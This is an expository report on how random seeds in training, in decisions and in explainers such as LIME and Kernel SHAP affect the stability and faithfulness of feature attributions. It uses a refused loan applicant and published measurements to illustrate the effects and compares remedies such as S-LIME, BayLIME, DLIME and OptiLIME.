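# Does injected randomness undermine the faithfulness of machine-learning explanations?

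## Where randomness enters a prediction and its explanation

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of default. Most modern models contain too many internal numbers for a person to work out from them why the model gave a particular output. Researchers have therefore built *explainers*, procedures that take a trained model and one of its predictions and describe what in the input led to that prediction. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these explanations to justify decisions, guide human review and meet legal duties. The most common kind is the *feature attribution*, which assigns each input feature (income, savings, length of the loan) a number measuring how much it contributed to the prediction.

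Many explainers, and many of the models they explain, use random numbers. These numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting number called the *seed*. The draws repeat if the seed, code and hardware behaviour stay the same, but changing the seed changes the draws and may change the explanation. That variation can mean that the explanation is false, or only that it is imprecise.

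### One refused loan

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the case of Alice, an applicant whom a credit-risk model turns down. They ran the same explainer twice on the same model and the same application. The model's output stayed the same, but the two lists of the three most important features had none in common.

Randomness can enter a case like Alice's at four points, the first of which is training, long before she applies. A neural network starts from random weights and works through its training examples in shuffled order. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and often fit each tree to a random part of the data. *Retraining*, meaning training a new model with the same data and recipe but a different seed, can then produce a model that scores Alice differently or gives her the same score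 for different reasons. Some recipes prevent this. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) switched off the random selection of rows and columns, and 50 boosted-tree models trained with 50 different seeds ranked the features identically.

*Decision-time randomness* is a random draw within the decision itself. A lender could settle borderline applications by lottery, and a language model normally picks each word at random from a list of weighted candidates. This randomness is not necessarily the main reason explanations are unfaithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) attributes only 5–15% of the mismatches between the explanations and the behaviour of one family of language models to the models' own inconsistency.

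Randomness can enter next through the explainer, which is where Alice's two lists began to differ. To find out what her savings contributed, an explainer needs the model's output without them, but the model cannot run with a blank field. SHAP, a widely used family of explainers, fills the gap with values from other people's records, called the *background data*. It usually samples both those records and the combinations of features to blank out. LIME, another popular explainer, fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input. There are exceptions here too. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that SHAP applied to a logistic regression returns the same explanation every time.

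Finally, engineers sometimes add noise on purpose. SmoothGrad averages the explanations for many copies of the input, each with a little noise added, to get a clearer explanation. Privacy methods add noise to results so that nobody can recover an individual's data from them.

Repeating the whole process from training onward produces all of this variation at once. Separating the sources requires holding one seed fixed while changing another. Caraker and colleagues did this with neural networks trained on a breast-cancer dataset. When they explained a single network 20 times, with a new sample of background data each time, 11% of the 435 pairs of features were unstable, meaning that the two features swapped places more than 10% of the time. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of pairs were unstable. This ratio may not apply to other datasets. Hwang and colleagues also found that retraining generally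 caused more disagreement than the explainer's own sampling on small datasets, but sampling caused more on their two large ones.

### The Shapley value

What would SHAP report if it drew no samples at all? The answer comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In the version for predictions, the players are the features. The earnings of a group of features $S$, written $v(S)$, are the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep Alice's values and background data supply the rest. With $d$ features in all, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

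$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ the number of features in the group. The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes on joining, taken over every order in which the features could join.

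Suppose the model used only two features, the loan amount (1) and the applicant's savings (2), and its output was the probability of default. With neither feature known, the output is $v(\text{none})=0.2$. The amount alone gives $v(1)=0.5$, the savings alone give $v(2)=0.3$, and both together give $v(1,2)=0.8$, the score on which the lender refused Alice. If the amount is added first, it raises the output by 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. If it is added after the savings, it raises the output by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8. Its share is the average of these two changes, 0.4. The savings add 0.1 when they come first and 0.3 when they come second, so their share is 0.2. The two shares add up to 0.6, the difference between the starting output of 0.2 and Alice's score of 0.8.

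This calculation is deterministic. The model, the input and the function $v$ determine one set of Shapley values, though different background data would change $v$ and therefore the correct values. Randomness enters because the exact calculation can require too much computation. Two features form four groups, but $d$ features form $2^d$. The lending data behind Alice's example have 16 features, so there are 65,536 groups. Hwang and colleagues allowed their main explainer to use at most 1,024 of these groups.

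### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a given input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) argues that debates about explanation go wrong because people confuse accuracy about the model with accuracy about the process that generated the data. Faithfulness concerns only the first. For example, Alice's savings might have little to do with whether she would repay a loan but still strongly affect the model's score. An attribution that gives her savings a large number would then be faithful, but a poor guide to credit risk.

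Watson also treats explanations of predictions as causal claims. Explaining why the model gave this output and no other commits us to a *counterfactual*, a claim about what the output would have been if some input had been different. Anyone with access to the model can easily check such a claim by changing the input and running the model again.

The *infidelity* measure of Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turns that check into a number:

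$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input, $\Phi$ the list of attributions, and $I$ a random change to the input. $I^{\top}\Phi$ multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's attribution and adds up the results, which gives the change in output expected from the attributions. The actual change is $f(x)-f(x-I)$. The measure squares the difference between the two and averages over many random changes, so a perfect score is zero.

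Suppose a model multiplies one feature by 0.30 and another by 0.28, then adds the products. If we test it by lowering one feature at a time by one unit, the attributions 0.30 and 0.28 predict every change exactly, so their infidelity is zero. If we swap the attributions, each prediction is off by 0.02, so the infidelity is $0.02^2=0.0004$.

The score depends on which changes one tries. Yeh and colleagues show that the best explanation is the model's gradient (its rate of change in each feature) for very small changes to single features, and the Shapley value for a particular way of blanking out groups of features. Other tests of faithfulness work quite differently, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

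### The target quantity and its estimate

The *target quantity* is the exact value that an explainer would report with unlimited computation. A single run gives an estimate of it. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, split the error of such estimates into two parts. KernelSHAP is the version of SHAP that samples groups of features and recovers the Shapley values by regression. With $\hat\beta$ for the estimated attributions and $\beta^*$ for the true ones,

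$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta-\beta^*\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta-\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta]\|^2+\|\mathbb{E}[\hat\beta]-\beta^*\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the variance, the scatter of the runs around their average. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the distance from that average to the truth. Covert and Lee explained one income prediction 250 times and found that nearly all of the error was variance. They also built a variant with provably no bias. Its variance shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, so four times the computation halves the typical error.

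In the same two-feature model, the true attributions are 0.30 and 0.28. Suppose an unbiased explainer estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.03. The estimated gap between them then has mean 0.02 and standard deviation $0.03\sqrt{2}\approx0.042$. The probability that the gap is negative, which puts the features in the wrong order, is $\Phi(-0.02/0.042)\approx0.32$, where $\Phi$ now stands for the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging 100 runs cuts the standard deviation to a tenth and the probability of a wrong order to about one in a million.

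Another explainer gives the same wrong answer, 0.28 and 0.30, on every run. A user who judged explainers by their consistency would choose this one. So would a user who compared infidelity on single runs, since the noisy explainer scores 0.0009 on average, worse than the constant one's 0.0004. The noisy explainer does better only after averaging its explanations, which over 100 runs lowers its infidelity to about 0.000009, while the constant explainer's stays at 0.0004.

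People who receive explanations rarely learn which kind of error they face. In 2022, Watson criticized the great majority of methods for not quantifying their error rates, and *RoSHAP* (2026) still describes attribution scores as random quantities that users often treat as fixed.

### Measures of stability

In this report, *stability* means how closely explanations agree when one repeats the same procedure. Much of the literature instead uses the word to mean that similar inputs receive similar explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls that property "continuity" and uses "consistency" for agreement on an identical input. An explainer that uses no random numbers gives the same explanation each time it runs on the same input, but it may still give very different explanations for two nearly identical applicants.

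Three measures of agreement recur in the research. *Top-k overlap*, or Jaccard similarity, compares the sets of the $k$ most important features in two runs. It is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so the order of features within each set doesn't matter. With $k=3$, two runs that share two of their top three features have four distinct features between them and score 2/4, or 0.5. If they share one, the score is 1/5. Alice's two lists share none and score zero. Some authors report the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the similarity.

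*Kendall's W* covers whole rankings and any number of runs. If $m$ runs each rank $n$ features, one adds up the ranks that each feature received and takes $Q$, the sum of squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

$$W=\frac{12\,Q}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

which is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when the totals show no common order. Three runs that rank three features 1-2-3, 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 give totals of 3, 7 and 8, so $Q=14$ and $W\approx0.78$. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) uses $1-W$ as its measure of uncertainty across repeated runs. The weakness of W, which *BayLIME* (2020) raises, is that it uses only ranks and gives all features equal weight. A swap between the two least important features lowers it as much as a swap at the top, where a refused applicant would notice.

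The *flip rate* of a pair of features has two definitions, and Caraker and colleagues use both. The first is the share of runs that put the pair in the opposite order to their average order, which is 32% in the example. They give the general formula as $\Phi(-\text{gap}/\text{noise})$, where the noise is the standard deviation of the difference between the two attributions. The second is the chance that two independent runs disagree on the order. If a single run reverses the average order with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which turns 32% into 43%. The maximum under both definitions is 50%. Caraker and colleagues checked the formula on retrained models, using 1,325 correlated pairs of features from six datasets. It fitted well where the gap was at least half the noise. Below that, it overestimated the flip rate, with a prediction of 40% against an observed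 18%.

A ranking is thus more repeatable when the gaps between its scores are wider. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, base a measure on this. They run an explainer 50 times on one input, estimate the spread of each feature's scores, and report how far down the ranking the features' scores stay clearly separated. The measure is a useful warning against reading much into the fifth and sixth places on a list. But it uses only the explainer's own output, so the explainer that always reports 0.28 and 0.30 would get a perfect score.

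### Three questions for any random explanation

No measure of agreement can therefore settle whether a varying explanation is false. That takes three questions:

1. What varies from run to run: the model, the decision, the explainer's sample, or noise that someone added?
2. Which function is the explanation faithful to?
3. Does more computation remove the variation?

In Alice's case, the explainer's sample changed while the model stayed the same, so each list was an imprecise explanation of the same model, and larger samples would bring the lists closer together. If the lender had retrained the model between runs, each list could have been exact for its own model, and more sampling would not have made them agree. With SmoothGrad, more draws do make the runs agree, but they converge on an average over inputs near Alice's application, which can differ from the explanation for the application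 itself. If a lottery had decided her application, an attribution could fully explain the probability the model gave her and still leave out the draw that led to her refusal.

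## LIME: an explanation fitted to random samples

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a model's prediction for one input by approximating the model's behaviour around that input with a linear formula. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits the formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Because LIME alters the copies at random, each run fits the formula to different data.

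### The algorithm

Suppose Alice's lender used LIME to explain her score. For data in tables, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ altered copies of her application (5,000 by default). Each numerical feature gets a new value from a normal distribution with the same spread as that feature in the training data, independently of the other features.
2. Run the model $f$ on every copy.
3. Give each copy $x_i$ a weight $\lambda_i=\exp(-d_i^2/2\kappa^2)$, where $d_i$ is its distance from Alice's application and $\kappa$, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
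4. Choose a few features to keep, often with LASSO, a regression method that adds features one at a time.
5. Fit a linear formula to the chosen features by minimizing

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\bigl(f(x_i)-\theta_0-\theta^{\top}z_i\bigr)^2+r\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

and report the coefficients $\theta$. Here $z_i$ is the copy with its features rescaled to a common spread, and the last term is the *ridge penalty*, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. By default $r=1$.

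For images, the first step hides random regions of the picture, and for text it deletes random words.

Only the first step uses random numbers, but for tables LIME's standard software draws twice. By default it sorts each numerical feature into four bins, and for every copy it picks a bin at random. The model can't take "second-lowest quarter of savings" as an input, so the software then draws a random value from within the bin. The linear formula uses only whether the copy shares Alice's bin, so two copies can be identical in the formula and still get different outputs from the model. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) leave out the binning because they believe it loses information without making the explanation easier to read.

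### Why the coefficients vary

LIME's target quantity is the set of coefficients it would report with unlimited copies. To see how far one run can be from it, take a single feature, leave out the penalty, and measure the feature and the output as differences from their weighted averages. Write $e_i$ for the part of the model's output that the best straight line misses at copy $i$. The error in the estimated coefficient is then

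$$\hat\theta-\theta=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i z_i e_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i z_i^2}.$$

The terms in the numerator are random and average zero, so they partly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt{N}$. The denominator grows like $N$, so the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, the same rate as for the unbiased version of KernelSHAP.

If the model is linear around Alice's application, every $e_i$ is zero and any sample gives the exact coefficient. So the coefficient varies from run to run because LIME fits a straight line to a curved model, using different random copies each time.

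Feature selection can turn small errors into different lists of features. At each step, LASSO adds the feature most strongly correlated with the part of the output the formula has not yet captured. When two features are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one is added first, and if the list has room for only one, the other is left out of the explanation.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) show this with a linear formula, $y=x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$, with independent features. Ordinary regression would recover all three coefficients exactly from any reasonable sample. But with 1,000 samples, LASSO picked $x_3$ before $x_2$ in roughly 20% of runs, so an explanation limited to two features would name the wrong second feature about that often. Their normal approximation accounts for this rate. When LASSO makes its second choice, the true gap between the two candidates' scores is 0.05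 and the estimated gap has a standard deviation of about 0.057, so the chance of the wrong order is $\Phi(-0.05/0.057)\approx0.19$.

The number of copies needed to order two features reliably grows with the inverse square of the gap between their attributions. In the earlier example, where the true attributions were 0.30 and 0.28, the order was wrong 32% of the time. If those estimates came from 1,000 copies, reducing the error rate to 1% would take about 24,000, and half the gap would require four times as many. If two features matter exactly equally, no number of copies will settle their order, but then neither order is more faithful.

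### Measurements from 2020 to 2023

The best-known measurements come from Zhou and colleagues. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features. The model had 500 trees and was about 95% accurate. They then used LIME to explain one of its predictions 100 times. Each run generated 1,000 new randomly altered copies of the input and listed five features, but only three features appeared consistently across the runs.

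In a further 20 runs, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.61 for the top feature alone, 1.0 for the top two and the top three, 0.66 for the top four and 0.59 for the top five. The same two features always filled the first two places, but their order varied. A similarity of 0.61 for first place means that 15 runs put one of them first and five runs put the other. A doctor who read only one explanation could not have known that the order changed between runs.

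The explanation of that prediction was less stable than most. Over 50 predictions from the same forest, the similarity of the top five features averaged 0.80. For a support-vector machine trained on the same data, it was only 0.18 in the one case tested.

The number of copies matters most when the model is slow. *BayLIME* describes an image classifier for which a 20-second limit allowed only about 100 copies, and three runs highlighted noticeably different parts of the same photograph of a dog. In a test on house prices that explained each prediction 200 times, agreement between the explanations, measured by Kendall's W, was very low with fewer than about 200 copies and rose quickly above that.

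Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the effect for three language classifiers and three text collections. They compared explanations made from 1,000 to 7,000 altered copies of a document with one made from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% for two of the collections but 71.5% for film reviews, which are longer and so give LIME more words to score. For the reviews, small changes in sample size made a large difference below about 4,000 copies. They also found that using only 500 copies, as an earlier study of LIME's sensitivity to changes in wording did, greatly overstates LIME's instability. However, their comparison changes the sample size and the random draw together, and they leave the source of the instability to future work.

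### Four remedies and what they cost

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, keeps drawing copies until a statistical test is satisfied. Each time LASSO is about to add a feature, the test compares the scores $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ of the two leading candidates. It accepts the choice only if

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{2s^2/n},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance that a single copy contributes to the gap, $n$ is the number of copies, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk that a repeat would reverse the order. If the test fails, the method estimates how many copies it needs and starts again. In the three-feature example, a run that happened to estimate the gap correctly would call for about 7,000 copies instead of 1,000. Because near-ties could keep the method running forever, the user sets a maximum.

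The table gives the average Jaccard similarity over 50 breast cancer predictions and 50 predictions of sepsis by a neural network. LIME used 1,000 copies, and S-LIME used at most 10,000 for breast cancer and 100,000 for sepsis.

| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | S-LIME on sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
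| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

S-LIME fits no worse than LIME, because it approximates the same target more closely. It needs more computation, though, and it can't correct a target that describes the model poorly. The sepsis network used 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time), and Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear formula with a few features may not suit such a model, a problem their similarity scores would not detect.

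BayLIME instead combines the sample with a *prior*, an estimate of the coefficients made beforehand, for example from explanations of similar inputs. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights of one, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha n}{\lambda+\alpha n}\,\hat\theta,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\theta$ the estimate from $n$ copies, and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ express confidence in each (this $\lambda$ is not the weight of a copy). With $\lambda/\alpha=200$, one of the settings in the *BayLIME* experiments, and 100 copies, the prior makes up two thirds of the answer. The random variation falls to a third of its former size, but two thirds of any error in the prior stays in every run. The paper acknowledges that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

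A prior can also improve the fit. The same paper tested this on two image classifiers with a planted "backdoor", a small pattern that forces a particular answer, so the true cause of the output was known. The prior came from a backdoor-detection tool. Overlap between the explanation and the true pattern, which measures faithfulness and not just agreement, rose slightly, from 0.385 with LIME to 0.406 with BayLIME for one classifier and from 0.599 to 0.637 for the other.

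DLIME, which Muhammad Rehman Zafar and Naimul Mefraz Khan proposed in 2019, removes the random draw. It groups the training data into clusters and fits the linear formula to real records close to the input, so every run gives the same explanation. But the formula then depends on which records are in the training data. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) point out in *OptiLIME* that it may approximate the model badly where those data are sparse. An unusual applicant, who might have the most reason to ask for an explanation, could therefore get the worst one. DLIME also needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

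OptiLIME adjusts the kernel width. A wide kernel gives weight to more copies over a larger range, which makes the coefficients more stable, but a straight line fits a curved model less well over that range. Visani, Bagli and Chesani measured both effects on a one-feature example and found that stability rose with the width while $R^2$, the share of the model's variation that the line captures, fell. With their method, the user sets a minimum $R^2$, such as 0.9, and an algorithm searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. They tried it on two people from a medical dataset, which took about two minutes each on a laptop. For one of them, reaching 0.9 required a narrower kernel, and the explanation remained unstable. The user could have made it more stable only by accepting a worse fit.

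In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) trained a model on loan records from several Italian financial institutions and used LIME ten times to explain its score for one applicant. The runs agreed well with one choice of kernel width and penalty, but gave completely different explanations with another. They caution that runs can agree without any of them being close to the model.

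The ridge penalty is a separate source of error. *OptiLIME* argues that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because penalties help with noisy data and the model's outputs contain no noise. However, the random values drawn within bins do add some. With a narrow kernel, most copies have tiny weights, so the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero. *GLIME* (2023) attributes much of LIME's instability to the same small weights, and presents a variant that reaches the same limit with far fewer copies. Averaging 100 runs of 1,000 copies doesn't remove the penalty's effect, because it pulls every run in the same direction. A single run of 100,000 copies reduces the effect, because the total weight of the data grows while the penalty stays the same.

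### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the early remedies keep LIME's random choice of copies. Stadler and colleagues instead choose the copies using the statistical theory of experimental design. Many of LIME's random copies fall so far from the input that their weights are almost zero, so running the model on them is wasteful. Their method, Green LIME, calculates in advance which points would give the most precise estimates of the coefficients, and places its copies there with a little random jitter. With one feature, the best design has two points, one on either side of the input.

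They tested this on a curve with a single feature, explaining 11 points 100 times each with only ten copies per run. Green LIME had the lower average error at every point except one at the edge of the data.

The Green LIME results also show that ordinary LIME can get the direction of an effect wrong when it uses so few random copies. With one feature, all rising lines have the same correlation with the model, and all falling lines have the opposite correlation. At one point the average correlation was 0.39 for LIME and 0.96 for Green LIME, which implies that about 30 of LIME's 100 runs got the direction wrong. The kernel there was extremely narrow, so almost none of the random copies fell close enough to the point to have much weight in the fit. At another point, the same calculation gives 13 wrong runs out of 100.

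The formula fits less well because the method samples the model in so few places. If the model curves between the chosen points, the formula will miss the curve, and jitter around those points will not help much. Changing where the copies fall also changes the quantity the method estimates, unless the model is linear in that neighbourhood. Stadler and colleagues assume a suitable kernel width, which they took from OptiLIME's procedure, and that procedure requires many runs of LIME. They have not yet extended the method to feature selection, the step that changes the list most.

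*ABLE* (2025) searches for the smallest changes that flip the model's decision and fits its formula to copies on both sides of that boundary. The result is arguably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but it differs from what LIME measures. More realistic copies don't necessarily make explanations more stable. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), ten explanations of each of 100 images gave an average Kendall's W of 0.889 for ordinary LIME, against 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants that fill the hidden regions with plausible image content.

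LIME's explanations still vary between runs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among the method's limitations, and Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, measured it on 50 cases from each of four datasets. For every run, they recorded the set of features that made up 80% of the total attribution and checked whether it matched the set given by the average of all runs. Every run matched for 11 of the 50 heart disease cases, five cases each in the diabetes and customer data, and none in the mobile phone data. The test is strict, since one extra feature counts as a mismatch. On the diabetes data, raising the number of copies from 100 to 5,000 greatly reduced the number of cases in which no run matched, but only slightly increased the number in which every run did.

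The same study found an error that more copies would not fix. On artificial data, LIME's lists at some noise levels matched the features that determined the outcome better than they matched the features the model relied on. Narrowing the kernel removed this discrepancy. The error probably arose because the default kernel was too wide for a model that curved sharply around the input.

### Fixing the seed

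LIME users are often advised to set the random seed in advance so that they get the same explanation every time. This works by repeating one random draw, so whatever error that draw contained remains in the explanation.

In the two-feature example, a user who fixes one of the 32% of seeds that give the wrong order will get that order on every rerun, as with the explainer that was always wrong. In the breast cancer experiment, a doctor using a fixed seed would have seen only one of the two orders. That is worse than seeing both, because the disagreement would at least have shown that the first two features are close.

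Before fixing a seed, a lender could try several and keep the one that gave the explanation easiest to defend, and the explanation would not show this. If the software restarts from the same seed for every applicant, it applies the same pattern of random changes to each, so similar applicants may receive similar errors.

Recording the seed is still good practice, because an auditor can then reproduce the exact explanation that an applicant received. But one has to rerun LIME with different seeds to find out whether the explanation is accurate enough to rely on. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) takes this approach to predictions. It defines a method as stable if its predictions vary little across seeds, and achieves stability by averaging many models fitted to random resamples of the data. Averaging also works for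 LIME if one averages the coefficients of all features before choosing which to list. This reduces the random error, and the spread between runs shows which places on the list are still uncertain. Errors from the penalty or a badly chosen kernel width remain, because they are much the same for every seed.

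## SHAP: rerunning the explanation of one refused loan

SHAP works much like LIME but leaves fewer settings to the user. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights, has no penalty and includes every possible group of features, or *coalition*. They also proved that only one set of additive attributions adds up to the prediction, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's attribution when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties.

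The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because the model has to run once for every combination of a coalition and a background record. For Alice there are 65,536 coalitions, and her model was trained on 790 past applications. Using all 790 as background data would take about 52 million runs to explain one refusal, and each extra feature would double that number.

### Two random choices

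Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, estimates the Shapley values from a smaller number of coalitions. It represents each coalition by a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with a one for every feature that keeps Alice's value. It fills the gaps from the background data and averages the model's outputs to get $v(z)$. Then it chooses the attributions $\phi$ that minimize

$$\sum_z \mu(z)\Bigl(v(\text{none})+\sum_i z_i\phi_i-v(z)\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(z)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

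where $s$ is the number of features in the coalition. The attributions must also add up to the difference between Alice's score and the average output.

In the earlier example with two features, loan amount and savings, the weights are equal and the errors are $\phi_1-0.3$ and $\phi_2-0.1$. The attributions must add up to 0.6, which is 0.2 more than the sum of 0.3 and 0.1, and the best fit adds 0.1 to each. This gives 0.4 and 0.2, the same values as the Shapley formula.

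The first random choice is which coalitions to evaluate. Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features, a coalition of one has about 3,400 times the weight of a coalition of eight. Kernel SHAP therefore evaluates every coalition of a given size when its budget allows, and samples the rest, as *RelShap* (2026) describes. For Alice, 32 coalitions have one feature present or one absent, and 240 have two present or two absent. Hwang and colleagues set a budget of 1,024, which covers all 272 and leaves 752 random draws from the other 65,262. Their budget was about half the default, which SHAP's documentation gives as 2,048 plus twice the number of features.

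The second random choice is the background data. The documentation suggests using the whole training set for small problems, and a single reference record or a summary of the data for larger ones. Another common practice is to draw a random sample. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that one can compute the attributions against each background record separately and average them. For a sample $B$ of $K$ records,

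$$\phi_i(B)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{b\in B}\phi_i(b),$$

where $\phi_i(b)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when one person, $b$, supplies all the missing values. A random sample therefore gives the right answer on average, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. If the attribution of Alice's savings had a standard deviation of 0.2 from one comparison person to the next, it would still have a standard deviation of about 0.02 between samples of 100 people.

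### Alice's five runs

Alice's case comes from German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants. An FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for data in tables, estimated a 0.94 probability that she was a bad risk. In one explanation, the main reasons were her savings, her employment history and the length of the loan. In the other, they were her checking account, existing loans and credit history.

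Hwang and colleagues also report five runs for this applicant, each with 100 randomly chosen background records:

| Feature | Median attribution | Lowest and highest | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Loan amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
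| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

These six features fill every top-three place in the five runs. Employment history, which was on one of Alice's two lists, is not among them. The first four features have similar medians, so modest errors can reorder them. But Alice's existing loans received an attribution of about 0.004 in at least three runs and 0.084 in another, roughly twenty times as much. A near-tie does not explain an error that large. It could have come from either random choice, since both varied.

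Alice is an extreme case, however. Hwang and colleagues count a feature as part of an applicant's "stable core" if at least four of the five runs put it in the top three. Alice has no such feature, but the median applicant in the same dataset has three, so most applicants would have received much the same three reasons on every run.

### Four datasets and five kinds of model

The full study covers four datasets: German Credit; Diabetes, a small medical dataset; ACS Income, from a United States census survey; and Give Me Some Credit, a large set of credit records from a prediction contest. On each, Hwang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks, one of them an FT-Transformer. To separate the sources of variation, they changed the model's seed while keeping the explainer's fixed, then changed the explainer's seed while keeping the model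 fixed. Each comparison used 100 background records and five runs, which form ten pairs.

The table shows how often two runs on the same FT-Transformer disagreed when the background records were a random sample. The leading feature for ACS Income was not reported.

| Dataset | Features | People explained | Top three differ | Leading feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
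| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | – |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the feature with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96–97% of runs, and most of the changes were in the lower ranks. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70.2% of runs, and for 67.7% of the people, the top feature differed among the five runs. If a lender had given each of these people only their main reason, a second run would have produced a different one for many of them.

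A method called Compress Then Explain chooses the background records more carefully, picking 100 that together resemble the whole training set. It cut disagreement about the leading feature on Give Me Some Credit from 42.9% to 32.0% of pairs, but the rate rose slightly on the two small datasets.

Repeated runs also disagreed substantially in a test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features. Kernel SHAP kept ten features for each explanation, the software's default since version 0.47. Two runs typically shared only about five of the ten, and their top three differed in 78–84% of pairs of runs. Because Kernel SHAP, like LIME, selected features first, small errors led to different lists.

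### Why distance hid the disagreement

A common way to compare two explanations is to treat each as a point and measure the straight-line distance between them. By this measure, the explanations changed almost not at all between runs. To judge whether the distances were large, Hwang and colleagues compared them with the distances between pairs of random explanations. Each random explanation had a total attribution of 0.4, distributed at random with most of it on about a third of the features. The share of real pairs that were farther apart than this baseline rounded to 0% for every dataset and model.

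Distance is a poor guide to order when the attributions are close together. Suppose one run gives four features attributions of 0.020, 0.019, 0.018 and 0.017, and the next gives them 0.017, 0.018, 0.019 and 0.020. The ranking is reversed, but the distance between the two explanations is only 0.0045. For ten features, as in Give Me Some Credit, the formula behind the baseline gives a threshold of about 0.125, nearly 30 times that distance, so the test could detect only very large changes.

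The baseline for rankings has the opposite problem. It is the average Jaccard distance between the top threes of two rankings, each made by slightly shuffling the same order at random. For German Credit, the baseline is 0.298. Replacing one of the three features produces a distance of 0.5, so any change in which features make the top three exceeds the baseline. The percentages "above the baseline" in this study are therefore the percentages of pairs with different top-three features. The changes are real, but exceeding the baseline is no additional evidence that they are larger than expected.

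The small gaps between attributions matter for faithfulness. If four features contribute almost equally, ranking any one of them first is imprecise, but the attributions may be nearly correct on every run. An explanation that gave all four numbers with their margins of error would hardly change between runs. The explanation becomes misleading when someone cuts the list to three features and presents their order as fact.

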